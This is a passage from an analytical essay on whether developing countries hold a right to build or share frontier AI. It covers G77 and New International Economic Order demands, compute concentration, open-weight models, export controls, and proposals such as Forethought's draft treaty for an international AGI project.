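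Several organisations outside government made bolder demands. Progressive International, a network of left-wing parties and movements, published a programme of action in 2024 under which developing countries would create AI together. The South Centre, a think tank that belongs to developing-country governments, called for a global fund, technology transfer and national control over training data in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026). Two coalitions of campaigners wanted a publicly owned computing facility that researchers from developing countries could use. They also sought a global moratorium on selling and using certain AI systems, including social scoring and AI-driven autonomous weapons, according to Lean's *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (2026).

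### Counting the demands

The table sorts eleven of these texts and proposals by the four claims.

| Text or proposal | Main demands | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Havana declaration, 2023 | Health know-how and open-source technology; nothing on AI | Receive |
| Resolution 78/311, 2024 | Training, technical help, an open market | Receive |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Open models, data, computing power, training; a dialogue of all states | Receive, vote |
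| Progressive International, 2024 | Joint development of AI, public data centres, technology transfer | Build, receive |
| BRICS, 2025 | Research capacity and autonomy, fair access, representation | Build, receive, vote |
| China's proposed organisation, 2025 | Help with AI, a part in coordinating rules | Receive, vote |
| South Centre, 2025–26 | Technology transfer, money for infrastructure, a return on national data | Receive, share |
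| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Affordable access to AI resources, shared benefits | Receive, share |
| Campaigners' joint statement, 2026 | Public computing facility, a voice, a moratorium on some uses | Receive, vote |
| Group of 77 at the Global Dialogue, 2026 | Training, transfer, computing capacity, money, a part in governance | Receive, vote |
| DR Congo at the Security Council, 2026 | A part in writing standards | Vote |

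Ten of the eleven texts contain a claim to receive something, six a claim to a vote, two a claim to a share, and two a claim to some freedom to build. None claims a right to build frontier AI in particular. The things developing countries would receive include computing power or data centres in at least five texts, training and skills in at least five, and open-source technology or open models in at least three.

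The texts differ in weight because rich countries also agreed to resolution 78/311 and the Compact. Those two record what developing countries could get as well as what they wanted. The classification also involves judgement. "Develop, adopt and deploy" in the New Delhi declaration could count as a claim to build, but the sentence is about access to resources and does not forbid others from obstructing a country's own project.

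Progressive International wants developing countries to pool their resources for "frontier technologies such as artificial intelligence". In UN reports, "frontier technologies" covers a broad group of new technologies, including gene editing and green energy. A government that uses the term may want an AI system to detect crop disease rather than a model that rivals the best in the world.

The governments that come closest to claiming the freedom to build, such as China's and India's, tend to be those with AI industries.

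The other countries might still be unwilling to give up this freedom. No government had formally asked them to, and states seldom defend a freedom that nobody is threatening. In the nuclear case, the Non-Aligned Movement defended the right to enrich uranium most firmly after Mohamed ElBaradei and George W. Bush proposed to restrict it. The count is therefore much stronger evidence of what developing countries want most at present than of how they would respond to a pooled body.

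### Who invokes 1974

The clearest official link to the New International Economic Order is the United Nations' *Towards a New International Economic Order* (2024), a report Guterres issued that July. The General Assembly still requests such reports under one of its agenda items. Guterres wrote that the main principles of the 1974 Declaration and Programme of Action "remain valid to this day" and then discussed AI.

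The remedies in the report are milder than those of 1974. Guterres recommended more flexible intellectual property rules, technology transfer, and better education and research in developing countries. He did not object to a few countries developing most frontier technologies, as long as the technologies spread through trade, investment and licensing. He thought they had stopped spreading this way because of complex inventions, overlapping patents, trade barriers and governments' efforts to bring supply chains home. On this reasoning, a country is owed access to technology and the means to use it, but not necessarily a role in developing it.

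Progressive International invokes the 1974 programme most directly and is the most critical of its methods. Its own programme, published for the fiftieth anniversary, has nearly the same name, the Program of Action on the Construction of a New International Economic Order. A declaration behind it says that economic liberation "will not be granted, but must be seized". The programme therefore proposes measures that developing countries could take without anyone else's permission, such as jointly leaving TRIPS, creating organisations to develop critical technologies, and building publicly owned data centres that they manage together.

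That programme accepts pooling among developing countries because most could not afford the infrastructure alone. But it calls for a Southern institution free of Northern control, and a rule confining frontier AI to one world body would prevent such an institution from working on frontier AI. Progressive International speaks for movements, not the G77, though it consulted people from across the bloc.

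More organisations invoke the right to development than invoke the 1974 programme. BRICS leaders mentioned the right in 2025. According to UNCTAD, a declaration prepared for its conference that year reaffirms the 1986 Declaration and the Global Digital Compact, among other agreements. The UN's expert mechanism on the right chose "Artificial Intelligence, Cultural Rights and the Right to Development" as the subject of a study. According to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI, Cultural Rights* (2026), the mechanism's chair, Klentiana Mahmutaj, prepared the study, and a panel discussed the draft in New York on 22 April 2026. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled a debate on the study for September.

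Two submissions to that study show what advocates think the right requires. South Centre's *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025) argues that poorer countries need technology transfer free of intellectual property barriers and "restrictive end-use requirements". Sellers and exporting governments use such requirements to control what a buyer may do with a technology. The argument resembles the G77's case against restrictive licences in the UNCTAD code. The submission also cites a 2023 paper co-written by Carlos Correa, the Argentine expert who in 1987 urged developing countries to accept a weaker version of that code.

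The *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study*, by the Indian research and advocacy group IT for Change and a partner organisation, focuses on the data that companies use to train AI. It warns of a "neo-colonial development project" and proposes a global framework for training data, with changes to trade-secret law. The South Centre wants governments to treat this data as a sovereign resource and get a fair return from its use.

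A claim to national data applies permanent sovereignty, the 1974 principle about oil and minerals, to text, images and records. It also strengthens the claim to a share, since a country would be asking for payment for something it contributed. But data is harder to withhold than oil. Companies have already copied much of it, and a developer that cannot get one country's data can often use another's. A country has more bargaining power over data that nobody has put online, such as hospital records or recordings in a language that few people write.

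The G77's language has become more cautious. Its July statement on AI mentions neither the New International Economic Order nor the right to development. In September its foreign ministers reaffirmed the right to development and the pursuit of a "just and equitable international economic order" in their *Ministerial Declaration* (2026). They added that the unfair structures in trade, finance and technology that had led to the group's creation "persist to this day". The G77 was making the same complaint as in 1974, but it was not asking governments to carry out the old programme. That may be a sensible tactic, since a request for computing power need not divide the General Assembly as the right to development now does.

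### Where the computing power is

The figures largely support the complaint that a few countries have most of the means to build AI. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* found that the United States had about a third of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers and more than half of their combined performance. It also found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none of seven major initiatives on AI governance. UNCTAD recommended a shared AI computing facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. At UNCTAD's conference in October 2025, leaders called for urgent investment and fair access to data and skills, according to UNCTAD's *From divides to dialogue*.

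Lists of supercomputers leave out many of the data centres that AI companies use. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the total computing performance of the AI clusters in their dataset, and China about 15 percent. They estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain, and companies have added a great deal of computing capacity since then.

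The campaigners' figure is higher. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) says that a handful of American and Chinese companies control more than 90 percent of AI data centre capacity. This figure measures who owns the machines, whereas Pilz and colleagues measured where they are. The difference matters to a government that attracts a foreign data centre. Malaysia may have thousands of chips on its territory, but an American owner can decide who uses them, and the American government can decide whether more are shipped there.

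The use of finished models is concentrated too. Lean cites an analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, in which American chatbots received about 93 percent of visits to the main AI model websites in August 2025, and Chinese ones about 6 percent. These figures exclude companies' use of downloaded models on their own servers, where China's share is probably larger.

Many people in the poorest countries are too badly connected to use much AI. Neither a right to build frontier models nor a free copy of one would help someone without a connection. According to Guterres's 2024 report, 35 percent of people in the least developed countries used the internet, compared with 93 percent in high-income countries. In 2023, 5G mobile networks covered 2.7 percent of the population in the least developed countries and 88.6 percent in high-income countries.

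### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training and then uses to produce answers. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and train it further on their own data, for example to improve its Swahili or add knowledge of a country's tax rules. The developer cannot take the copies back or switch them off.

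For a developing country, the release of an open-weight model is a form of technology transfer that needs no treaty. It also avoids the bargaining problem that Vaitsos described, because the model itself costs almost nothing and the buyer doesn't have to negotiate. A weak buyer gets the same model as a strong one, subject to the developer's licence terms.

A country that receives open model weights gets a finished product it can adapt, which is more than the claim to a share requires but less than the claim to receive could cover. Most developers that publish weights keep their training data private, and often much of the code. Publishing weights also doesn't pass on the experience of running a large training effort, which engineers mostly learn by doing. A country can therefore use open models for years and still be unable to train one from scratch. Afrigen, the South African vaccine company,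 had a similar problem when it had Moderna's published information but not its help.

Running the model also takes hardware. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so a user would need at least 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. Smaller models can run on an ordinary computer, but they are less capable. The campaigners therefore stress that even open models often depend on private companies to host and distribute them.

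The best downloadable models are Chinese and are some months behind the best that companies offer to the public. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag at about three months in late 2025. The gap can be large on difficult work. On Amazon's own coding test, its open model Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Ergo cost a tenth as much to use, which may matter more to a ministry with a small budget. Leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so open models are further behind the frontier than public comparisons suggest.

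A delay of some months is not a serious problem for most of what the G77 says it wants, such as better schools, clinics and public services. It matters much more in cyber security or military competition, where the country with the newest system may have an advantage. Open models therefore weaken the argument that development requires a national frontier programme more than they weaken the security argument for one.

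The arrangement depends on companies continuing to publish. They do so to attract customers, set standards or weaken competitors. They can stop when publishing no longer benefits them, and a developing country has no right to the next version.

### Export controls

Governments can also restrict the supply. Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, under rules it has changed several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including India, Brazil and nearly all of Africa, while exempting about eighteen close allies and partners. It would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not those of open models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, before companies had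 to comply with most of it.

Such a cap is legally only a refusal to sell, but its effect would have been close to a ban on building frontier AI, because no developing country except perhaps China could have replaced those chips. Under China's broad view of the freedom to build, the cap would have violated that freedom.

In June 2026 the American government used the same kind of power over finished models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

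The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it showed foreign customers how little control they have over a model that runs on someone else's computers. A company in Nairobi that had built a product on one of those models could not have appealed to any treaty. The TRIPS duty on technology transfer would not have helped, because Kenya is not one of the least developed countries. Someone who had downloaded an open model could have kept using it throughout.

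China has begun to restrict exports as well. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, though foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

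The exemption protects the models developing countries have already downloaded. Even under simplified licensing, however, the Chinese government could decide whether they get later models. The draft does not necessarily contradict China's defence of every country's right to develop AI, since China can say it is guarding against misuse. But the United States gives much the same reason for its own controls.

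## Proposals to pool frontier AI and what they offer other states

Export controls let a single government decide who gets advanced AI. Several researchers want governments to make such decisions together, and some also want them to build the most capable systems together. Their proposals have names like "CERN for AI", "Intelsat for AGI" and "IAEA for AI", and are easy to confuse. They differ most importantly, for a state that claims a right to AI, in whether they would let others keep building such systems.

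A pooled body would prevent anyone else from developing frontier AI without its permission. A joint laboratory would leave national and private projects free to continue. An inspectorate would set standards and check whether others meet them, but would not develop AI itself. Only the pooled body would remove a state's freedom to build frontier AI, though an inspectorate with very strict standards could come close to a ban. The governments now calling for an inspectorate have not asked for standards that strict.

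States can also restrict AI development without creating an international body. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI risk. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) urged every country to require AI companies to get a license before they develop or release a system, and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself.

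### The Forethought draft treaty

In January 2026 Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a detailed plan for a pooled body that ends with a draft treaty in plain English. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, more cheaply than they do it. The author expects many of the details to be wrong, but wants a plan to exist in case political opinion suddenly changes. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites.

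The plan has nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. The last four could threaten to withhold chips or chip-making equipment if the United States went ahead alone. Developing countries have no comparable leverage, and none is a founder. Any other country, including China, may buy in later.

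The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. The treaty reserves 10 percent for all countries "in good standing". The remaining 23 percent would go on sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. One or more existing AI companies would build the systems under contract, with half the computing power on American territory.

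Votes are proportional to equity, but companies and individuals get no votes. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. They include when to release a model's weights, whom to exclude from membership and which countries are in good standing. The nine founders hold 67 percent, just over two thirds, so the rest of the world could not block a major decision even if it bought every available share and voted together.

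The plan's summary adds that two thirds of the founders must also agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty omits this condition. The condition matters most at the beginning, before anyone buys the shares on sale. At that point the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points already allocated, or 67.5 percent, and could make major decisions alone if only those shares counted.

The summary and the treaty also differ on frontier training runs outside the project. In the summary, members ban them all, but the treaty sets up a licensing system. A member may train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations if the organisation approves and can verify that the model will not be able to automate much of AI research. The organisation can change that threshold. A ministry that adapts an existing open model to its own language would normally stay far below it. But the organisation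 would decide whether to publish the weights of its own models, so it would also control much of the future supply of open models.

A country that declines to join does not keep its freedom to build. To be in good standing, it must not try to train a model above the threshold without permission, and must not attack members. In return it gets:

- a fraction of the profits;
- paid access to models that the organisation opens to outsiders, and trade in products made with AI;
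- a commitment that nobody will use the organisation's AI to violate its sovereignty;
- a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", which the treaty does not define.

The treaty gives only members the right to buy the most advanced chips. Countries that lose good standing are cut off from all AI-related trade. A state could still refuse to sign, but refusing would put it at a serious disadvantage.

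### What India and Kenya would get

Half of the reserved 10 percent goes to countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population. Suppose all 193 UN members are in good standing and the world has 8.3 billion people, including 1.47 billion in India and 58 million in Kenya.

1. The equal half gives each country 5 percent divided by 193, or 0.026 percent of the equity.
2. India has 17.7 percent of the world's people, so it gets 17.7 percent of the other half, or 0.89 percent of the equity. Its total is 0.91 percent.
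3. Kenya has 0.7 percent of the world's people and gets 0.035 percent from that half. Its total is 0.06 percent.

The treaty does not make clear whether the founders share in the reserved 10 percent. It gives members all the benefits of non-members in good standing, which suggests that they do. But it fixes the founders' equity at 52 and 15 percent, and those figures would be too low if the founders received more from the reserve. China might lose good standing if it kept training its own large models. The table assumes that the remaining countries would then divide China's share, which the treaty does not specify.

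| Countries sharing the 10 percent | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| All 193 UN members | 0.91% | 0.06% |
| All except the nine founders | 1.00% | 0.07% |
| All except the founders and China | 1.23% | 0.07% |

India's reserved share therefore comes very close to 1 percent of the equity, but even 1.23 percent would not give it a seat on the board of governors. A seat requires more than 1 percent of *investment*, and countries apparently get their reserved shares without investing anything. The treaty also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, so a non-member probably could not vote with its reserved shares.

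Under Forethought's plan, India could join and buy a seat. The plan's author expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members invested that much in total, a seat would cost just over $10 billion. India might find the money, but Kenya would struggle to, since the price is more than three times what Guterres suggested for a fund to help all developing countries with AI. Intelsat's 1964 rules let small investors combine their stakes to get a seat, but Forethought's plan has no such provision.

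The reserved shares could still be valuable. If the organisation paid out $1 trillion in profits in one year and all 193 countries shared the reserve, India would get about $9 billion, or $6 per person. Kenya would get about $600 million, or $10 per person, because half the reserve is split equally among countries, which favours smaller ones. The United States would get $520 billion, or about $1,500 per person, though it would have paid for its stake. The 1974 Charter gave every state a right to benefit from technology but set no amount. Forethought's treaty sets a percentage, though it lets the founders decide which countries qualify.

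Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* admits that the project's founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that no fairer arrangement may be feasible. According to a footnote, this assumes that the project needs the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence. The author concedes that a UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but thinks governments are less likely to create one. The author has also become more hesitant about the idea of an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

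Intelsat's history gives some support for starting with unequal terms. An American company held about 61 percent of it in 1964, but the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 percent. Forethought's proposed treaty is also temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the United States could block any amendment, and the other members may have much less to bargain with once AGI exists.

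### Four looser arrangements

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, describes a "CERN for AI" that would start small and gradually become the leading developer. He leaves open whether competing with it would be illegal. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes a joint laboratory for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI resources but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave development to companies and let the whole world buy shares in them. In September 2026 a group of national leaders called for stronger oversight; *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text and lists the signatories.

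| Proposal | Members | Votes | Benefits | Limits on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | The United States and partners first, eventually all countries | Unsettled | Access to the best models; weaker ones to run locally | None at first; perhaps a ban later |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers, with looser roles for others | Left to the founders | Guaranteed access; licences for all members or by contribution | None |
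| Bostrom | Anyone who can buy shares | By shareholding, with some shares carrying more votes | Profits | With one company, governments may hold back its rivals; with several, none |
| Leaders' call | UN member states | Not specified | Scientific capacity, expertise and help with evaluation | Safety rules, no ban on building |

Brundage argues that advanced AI exposes everyone to risk, so everyone deserves a share of its benefits as compensation. This moral argument does not depend on a country's need or contribution, so a country with no AI industry could use it as readily as one with a large industry. But wide distribution is the last of four steps in Brundage's plan. The members first build secure chips and data centres, then work on safety, and then develop systems well beyond human intelligence. Some useful products would come out earlier, but a country outside the project would have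 to trust its members to share the main benefits once they had them. Brundage accepts that developing countries might reasonably fear being shut out, and wants a serious commitment to distribution to reassure them.

Brundage's ideas on voting are tentative. He would require wider agreement for the most important decisions, and suggests that randomly chosen people make some of them, because they would have no stake in a rival project. He worries that a country with a secret programme could use its vote to slow the joint one. Until any law forbade rival projects, members would track them through surveillance and espionage, as they already do.

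The bridge-power laboratory would use the freedom to build AI rather than restrict that freedom. Abecassis and colleagues argue that without such a laboratory, mid-sized economies have to depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind. They do not think open models solve this, because governments may cite security reasons to stop companies from publishing the strongest ones. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

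Computing power is the partnership's weak point. According to the blueprint, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 advanced chips in October 2025, while the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them. The European Union had committed more than €20 billion to AI infrastructure. In February 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend almost $700 billion that year. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership need not match American spending, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier for less. The partnership would also run largely on American chips, so an American export ban could stop it.

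A country with few engineers or data centres is not a bridge power, and the blueprint leaves the founders to decide what such a country would get. It might become a research partner or buy a licence. Abecassis and colleagues expect a group of countries with different interests to find it harder than a single country would to withhold technology from everyone else. That is plausible, but it would not give outsiders a right to the technology.

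French president Emmanuel Macron made a similar proposal at the UN in September 2026 that might help such countries more. *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026) reports that he wanted countries to pool money and computing power for a joint open-source frontier model that outsiders could also use. He did not want it to replace other projects. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he also thought every region should develop its own models and computing power.

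Bostrom's model needs the fewest new institutions because it resembles existing arrangements. Foreign governments and citizens would buy shares in American AI companies, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent per country. The American government would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them. Shareholders would get profits and votes, but not equally. In Bostrom's example, three classes of share carry one, ten and 1,000 votes. The classes with more votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

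Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to argue that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than an American government project. The coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and about 0.96 for a national project in which only Americans had a stake, all of them equal. Share ownership would therefore be more equal than a purely American project, but still extremely unequal. Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence. Governments and charities with enough money could buy shares for them. Forethought's reserve is small, but Kenya would get something from it without having to buy anything.

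### The leaders' call of September 2026

The leaders' call is much more modest than any of the plans to build AI jointly. The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They call on governments to develop common standards, report serious incidents to one another, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

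Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the call when it was launched on 21 September, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Most were European, but William Ruto of Kenya, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Lawrence Wong of Singapore also signed. Their support suggests that some developing countries accept international checks on AI, at least when the checks come with help and leave them free to build it. The call also warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, but it does not specify who would pay for the help or how voting in the new institution would work.

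The UN's existing AI bodies can assess evidence and bring governments together, but they cannot stop anyone. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, expects no chance to strengthen them until a review in 2027 or 2028 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Governments could pass new resolutions sooner. Oweke thinks any larger UN role depends on convincing the American government, and he calls that "an extremely uphill task".

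### The American objection

The United States opposes even the weaker proposals. At the UN in September 2025, Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). A year later, Donald Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in a speech to the General Assembly (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that neither the United States nor China backed the leaders' call.

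The next day the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for safeguards and wanted the world to stop any one company or country from concentrating AI's power in its own hands. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global safety standards through the G20. Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

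Kratsios had given his reasons most fully in New Delhi that February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that rules should be local because they should fit the needs of particular peoples. He thought that centralised control could become a tool of tyranny, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also thought that joining international efforts could be purely symbolic or a "sacrifice of national self-determination". Developing countries have long used the language of self-determination against the United States.

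He offered them American technology instead. Countries could buy chips, data centres and models, with help from American development lenders and volunteer engineers, while their own companies built parts of the system. This partly meets the claim to receive the technology, but on terms that suit the seller. Buyers get no vote, and an exporter can change its terms, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026.

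The refusal is not quite total. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that a State Department official saw value that month in coordinating on "real-world harms". But *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that the United States is determined to minimise the role of international bodies rather than counter China by leading them.

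Forethought's plan would give the United States a majority to overcome this resistance. Its author openly argues that the plan would entrench American dominance. Even so, the United States would need other founders' votes for major decisions once enough shares were sold, and would have to give every founder the power to shut down data centres on American soil. The author doubts it would accept the shutdown power. Giving India a board seat without payment, or letting Kenya vote with its reserved shares, would make the body fairer but reduce American control further.

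## Whether the history supports an objection to pooling

Some governments already object to letting a few countries hold AI back for everyone. In September 2026 Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that slowing frontier AI should not become "a new form of gatekeeping". He warned that a safety agenda could turn into technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held the others back, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said more bluntly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," as quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix's survey of the speeches.

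Neither man was discussing a pooled body, and neither gave a full argument against one. The argument below is a reconstruction from remarks like these and from the texts of 1974 and 1986, and is not any government's stated position.

1. States, or the peoples they represent, hold a right to technology.
2. The right has legal or moral force today.
3. It includes the freedom to build the most advanced systems.
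4. A pooled body would infringe that freedom.
5. Shared safety does not justify the infringement.

If all five premises are true, members of a pooled body would wrong an outside state by stopping it from building frontier AI. Any state may decline to sign a treaty, so an outside state needs this argument only if members act against it anyway or if it wants to persuade others that the body is unjust.

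The word "force" also has three meanings here. A right has legal force if a court or arbitrator could apply it, and moral force if others ought to respect it even when no court would make them. It has rhetorical force if invoking it helps a government win votes and shape drafts, whether or not the argument is sound.

### Whose right, and with what force

The 1974 Charter gives rights to states, the 1986 Declaration to persons and peoples, and the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights to individuals. A people's right to develop does not by itself establish a government's right to train a large model, because the two rights have different holders.

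States are also free to build AI because no general rule of international law forbids it, but that freedom does not oblige other states to refrain from interfering. The objection to pooling depends on such an obligation.

The 1974 texts do not establish that claim in law. They were recommendations, and the arbitrator in Texaco v. Libya refused to treat the Charter's article on nationalisation as custom. The right to development binds only the African states that have joined the African Charter. Objectors have a better basis in an older customary rule that forbids states to coerce one another over matters each may decide for itself, such as its economic system. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken this rule by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. It did not regard the American aid cut-off and trade embargo as breaches of the rule, although the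 embargo did breach a treaty between the two countries. A state that lost its supply of chips would therefore probably need to rely on a treaty. World Trade Organization rules might help, but they contain an exception for essential security interests.

The moral claim does not depend on what the General Assembly decided in 1974 or on what states have signed. If a few governments control a technology that changes every economy, everyone else will live on terms those governments set, and people have good reason to resist that. But a country can avoid domination either by having its own system or by having a secure say in a common one, so this is as much a reason to want a share and a vote as it is to build. Poverty is a reason for a country to receive help, but it does not favor building over pooling either.

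The rhetorical force of the right to development is easier to show. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN lists the right among the subjects India will highlight at the General Assembly in 2026. Deccan Herald's *Disinterring the NIEO* finds that the 1970s programme persists in climate talks, where developing countries have argued that a fair treaty would bind only rich ones. That argument shaped the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited emissions only in industrial countries. But the United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified it, and the later Paris Agreement expects commitments from every party.

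### Whether the right reaches the frontier

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), Daniel Stauffacher, who writes for the ICT4Peace Foundation, separates three things governments mean by "sovereign AI": control over data centres and cloud services, the ambition to train frontier-class models at home, and the power to set national rules. A pooled body conflicts mainly with the ambition to train models at home, because a country could keep its own data centres and privacy law and still send its best researchers to a common project.

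The 1974 texts offer little direct support for that ambition. The closest phrase is "indigenous technology", which under the Charter all states should help developing countries create in forms suited to their economies and needs. A system that helps rural clinics diagnose tuberculosis fits that description better than a model built to match the best in the world.

Objectors can reply that a general freedom normally covers the difficult cases too. The Charter gives states sovereignty over all their economic activities, with no exception for advanced ones. Many non-aligned states read article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same way and hold that the right to nuclear energy includes enrichment. India's mission told the Security Council, in an undated statement, that "access to technologies for developmental uses must not be restricted" (Permanent Mission of India to the UN). That principle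 is hard to apply to a frontier model, because the same model may help design both vaccines and weapons.

A limit on frontier training could also come to cover much more than the frontier. Suppose a treaty requires permission for any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations, and the price of computing halves every two years. A run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $31 million in ten years, so a rule written for a handful of companies would then apply to projects that many governments and some universities could afford.

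Stauffacher proposes a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations, combined with a test of what the system can do, and wants the UN's scientific panel to review it regularly. A review could raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, or lower it as better algorithms produce more capable systems from the same computing power. The reviewer therefore decides how much freedom remains, and under Forethought's draft treaty the reviewer would be the pooled body itself.

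The texts support a general freedom to build AI reasonably well, but they only weakly support a freedom to build at the frontier. A government that relies on them would do better to contest the threshold than to claim a specific right to the most advanced systems.

### What members may do to outsiders

Freely joining a pooled body does not infringe a state's freedom, since sovereignty includes the power to make binding promises. The Charter itself provides for this. Under article 4, states are free to enter multilateral arrangements, and article 12 extends the Charter's provisions to groups to which states have transferred some of their powers. Article 12 also requires members to ensure that their group's policies have full regard for the interests of outsiders, especially developing countries.

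The choice to join might not be entirely free, because under Forethought's plan, a country that trains large models without permission loses all AI-related trade. Members would be using trade to make another government stop an activity within its own borders, which goes further than withholding their own products. Article 32 of the Charter, which is not binding, condemns economic measures that coerce a state into subordinating its sovereign rights, and that description fits this case well.

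*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) goes further against states outside the agreement. It would stop work on AI far beyond human ability until it is safe to continue. Its nonproliferation measures mainly target those states, starting with export controls on chips and the machines that make them. Depending on events, members could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt or slow the work. A jointly monitored project appears only later, as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

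An outside state would have a much stronger legal objection to an attack on its data centre than to an embargo. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, so the state could object without relying on the 1974 texts. Those texts would not protect it if the Council ordered it to stop, because article 33 of the 1974 Charter leaves the UN Charter and action taken under it unaffected. The United States and China can each veto such an order, so both would have to support it or abstain.

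The premise about infringement is therefore true of some methods of enforcement, but not of pooling itself. A body whose members merely refused to share their own work with outsiders would infringe little that international law protects.

### Safety as a reason to interfere

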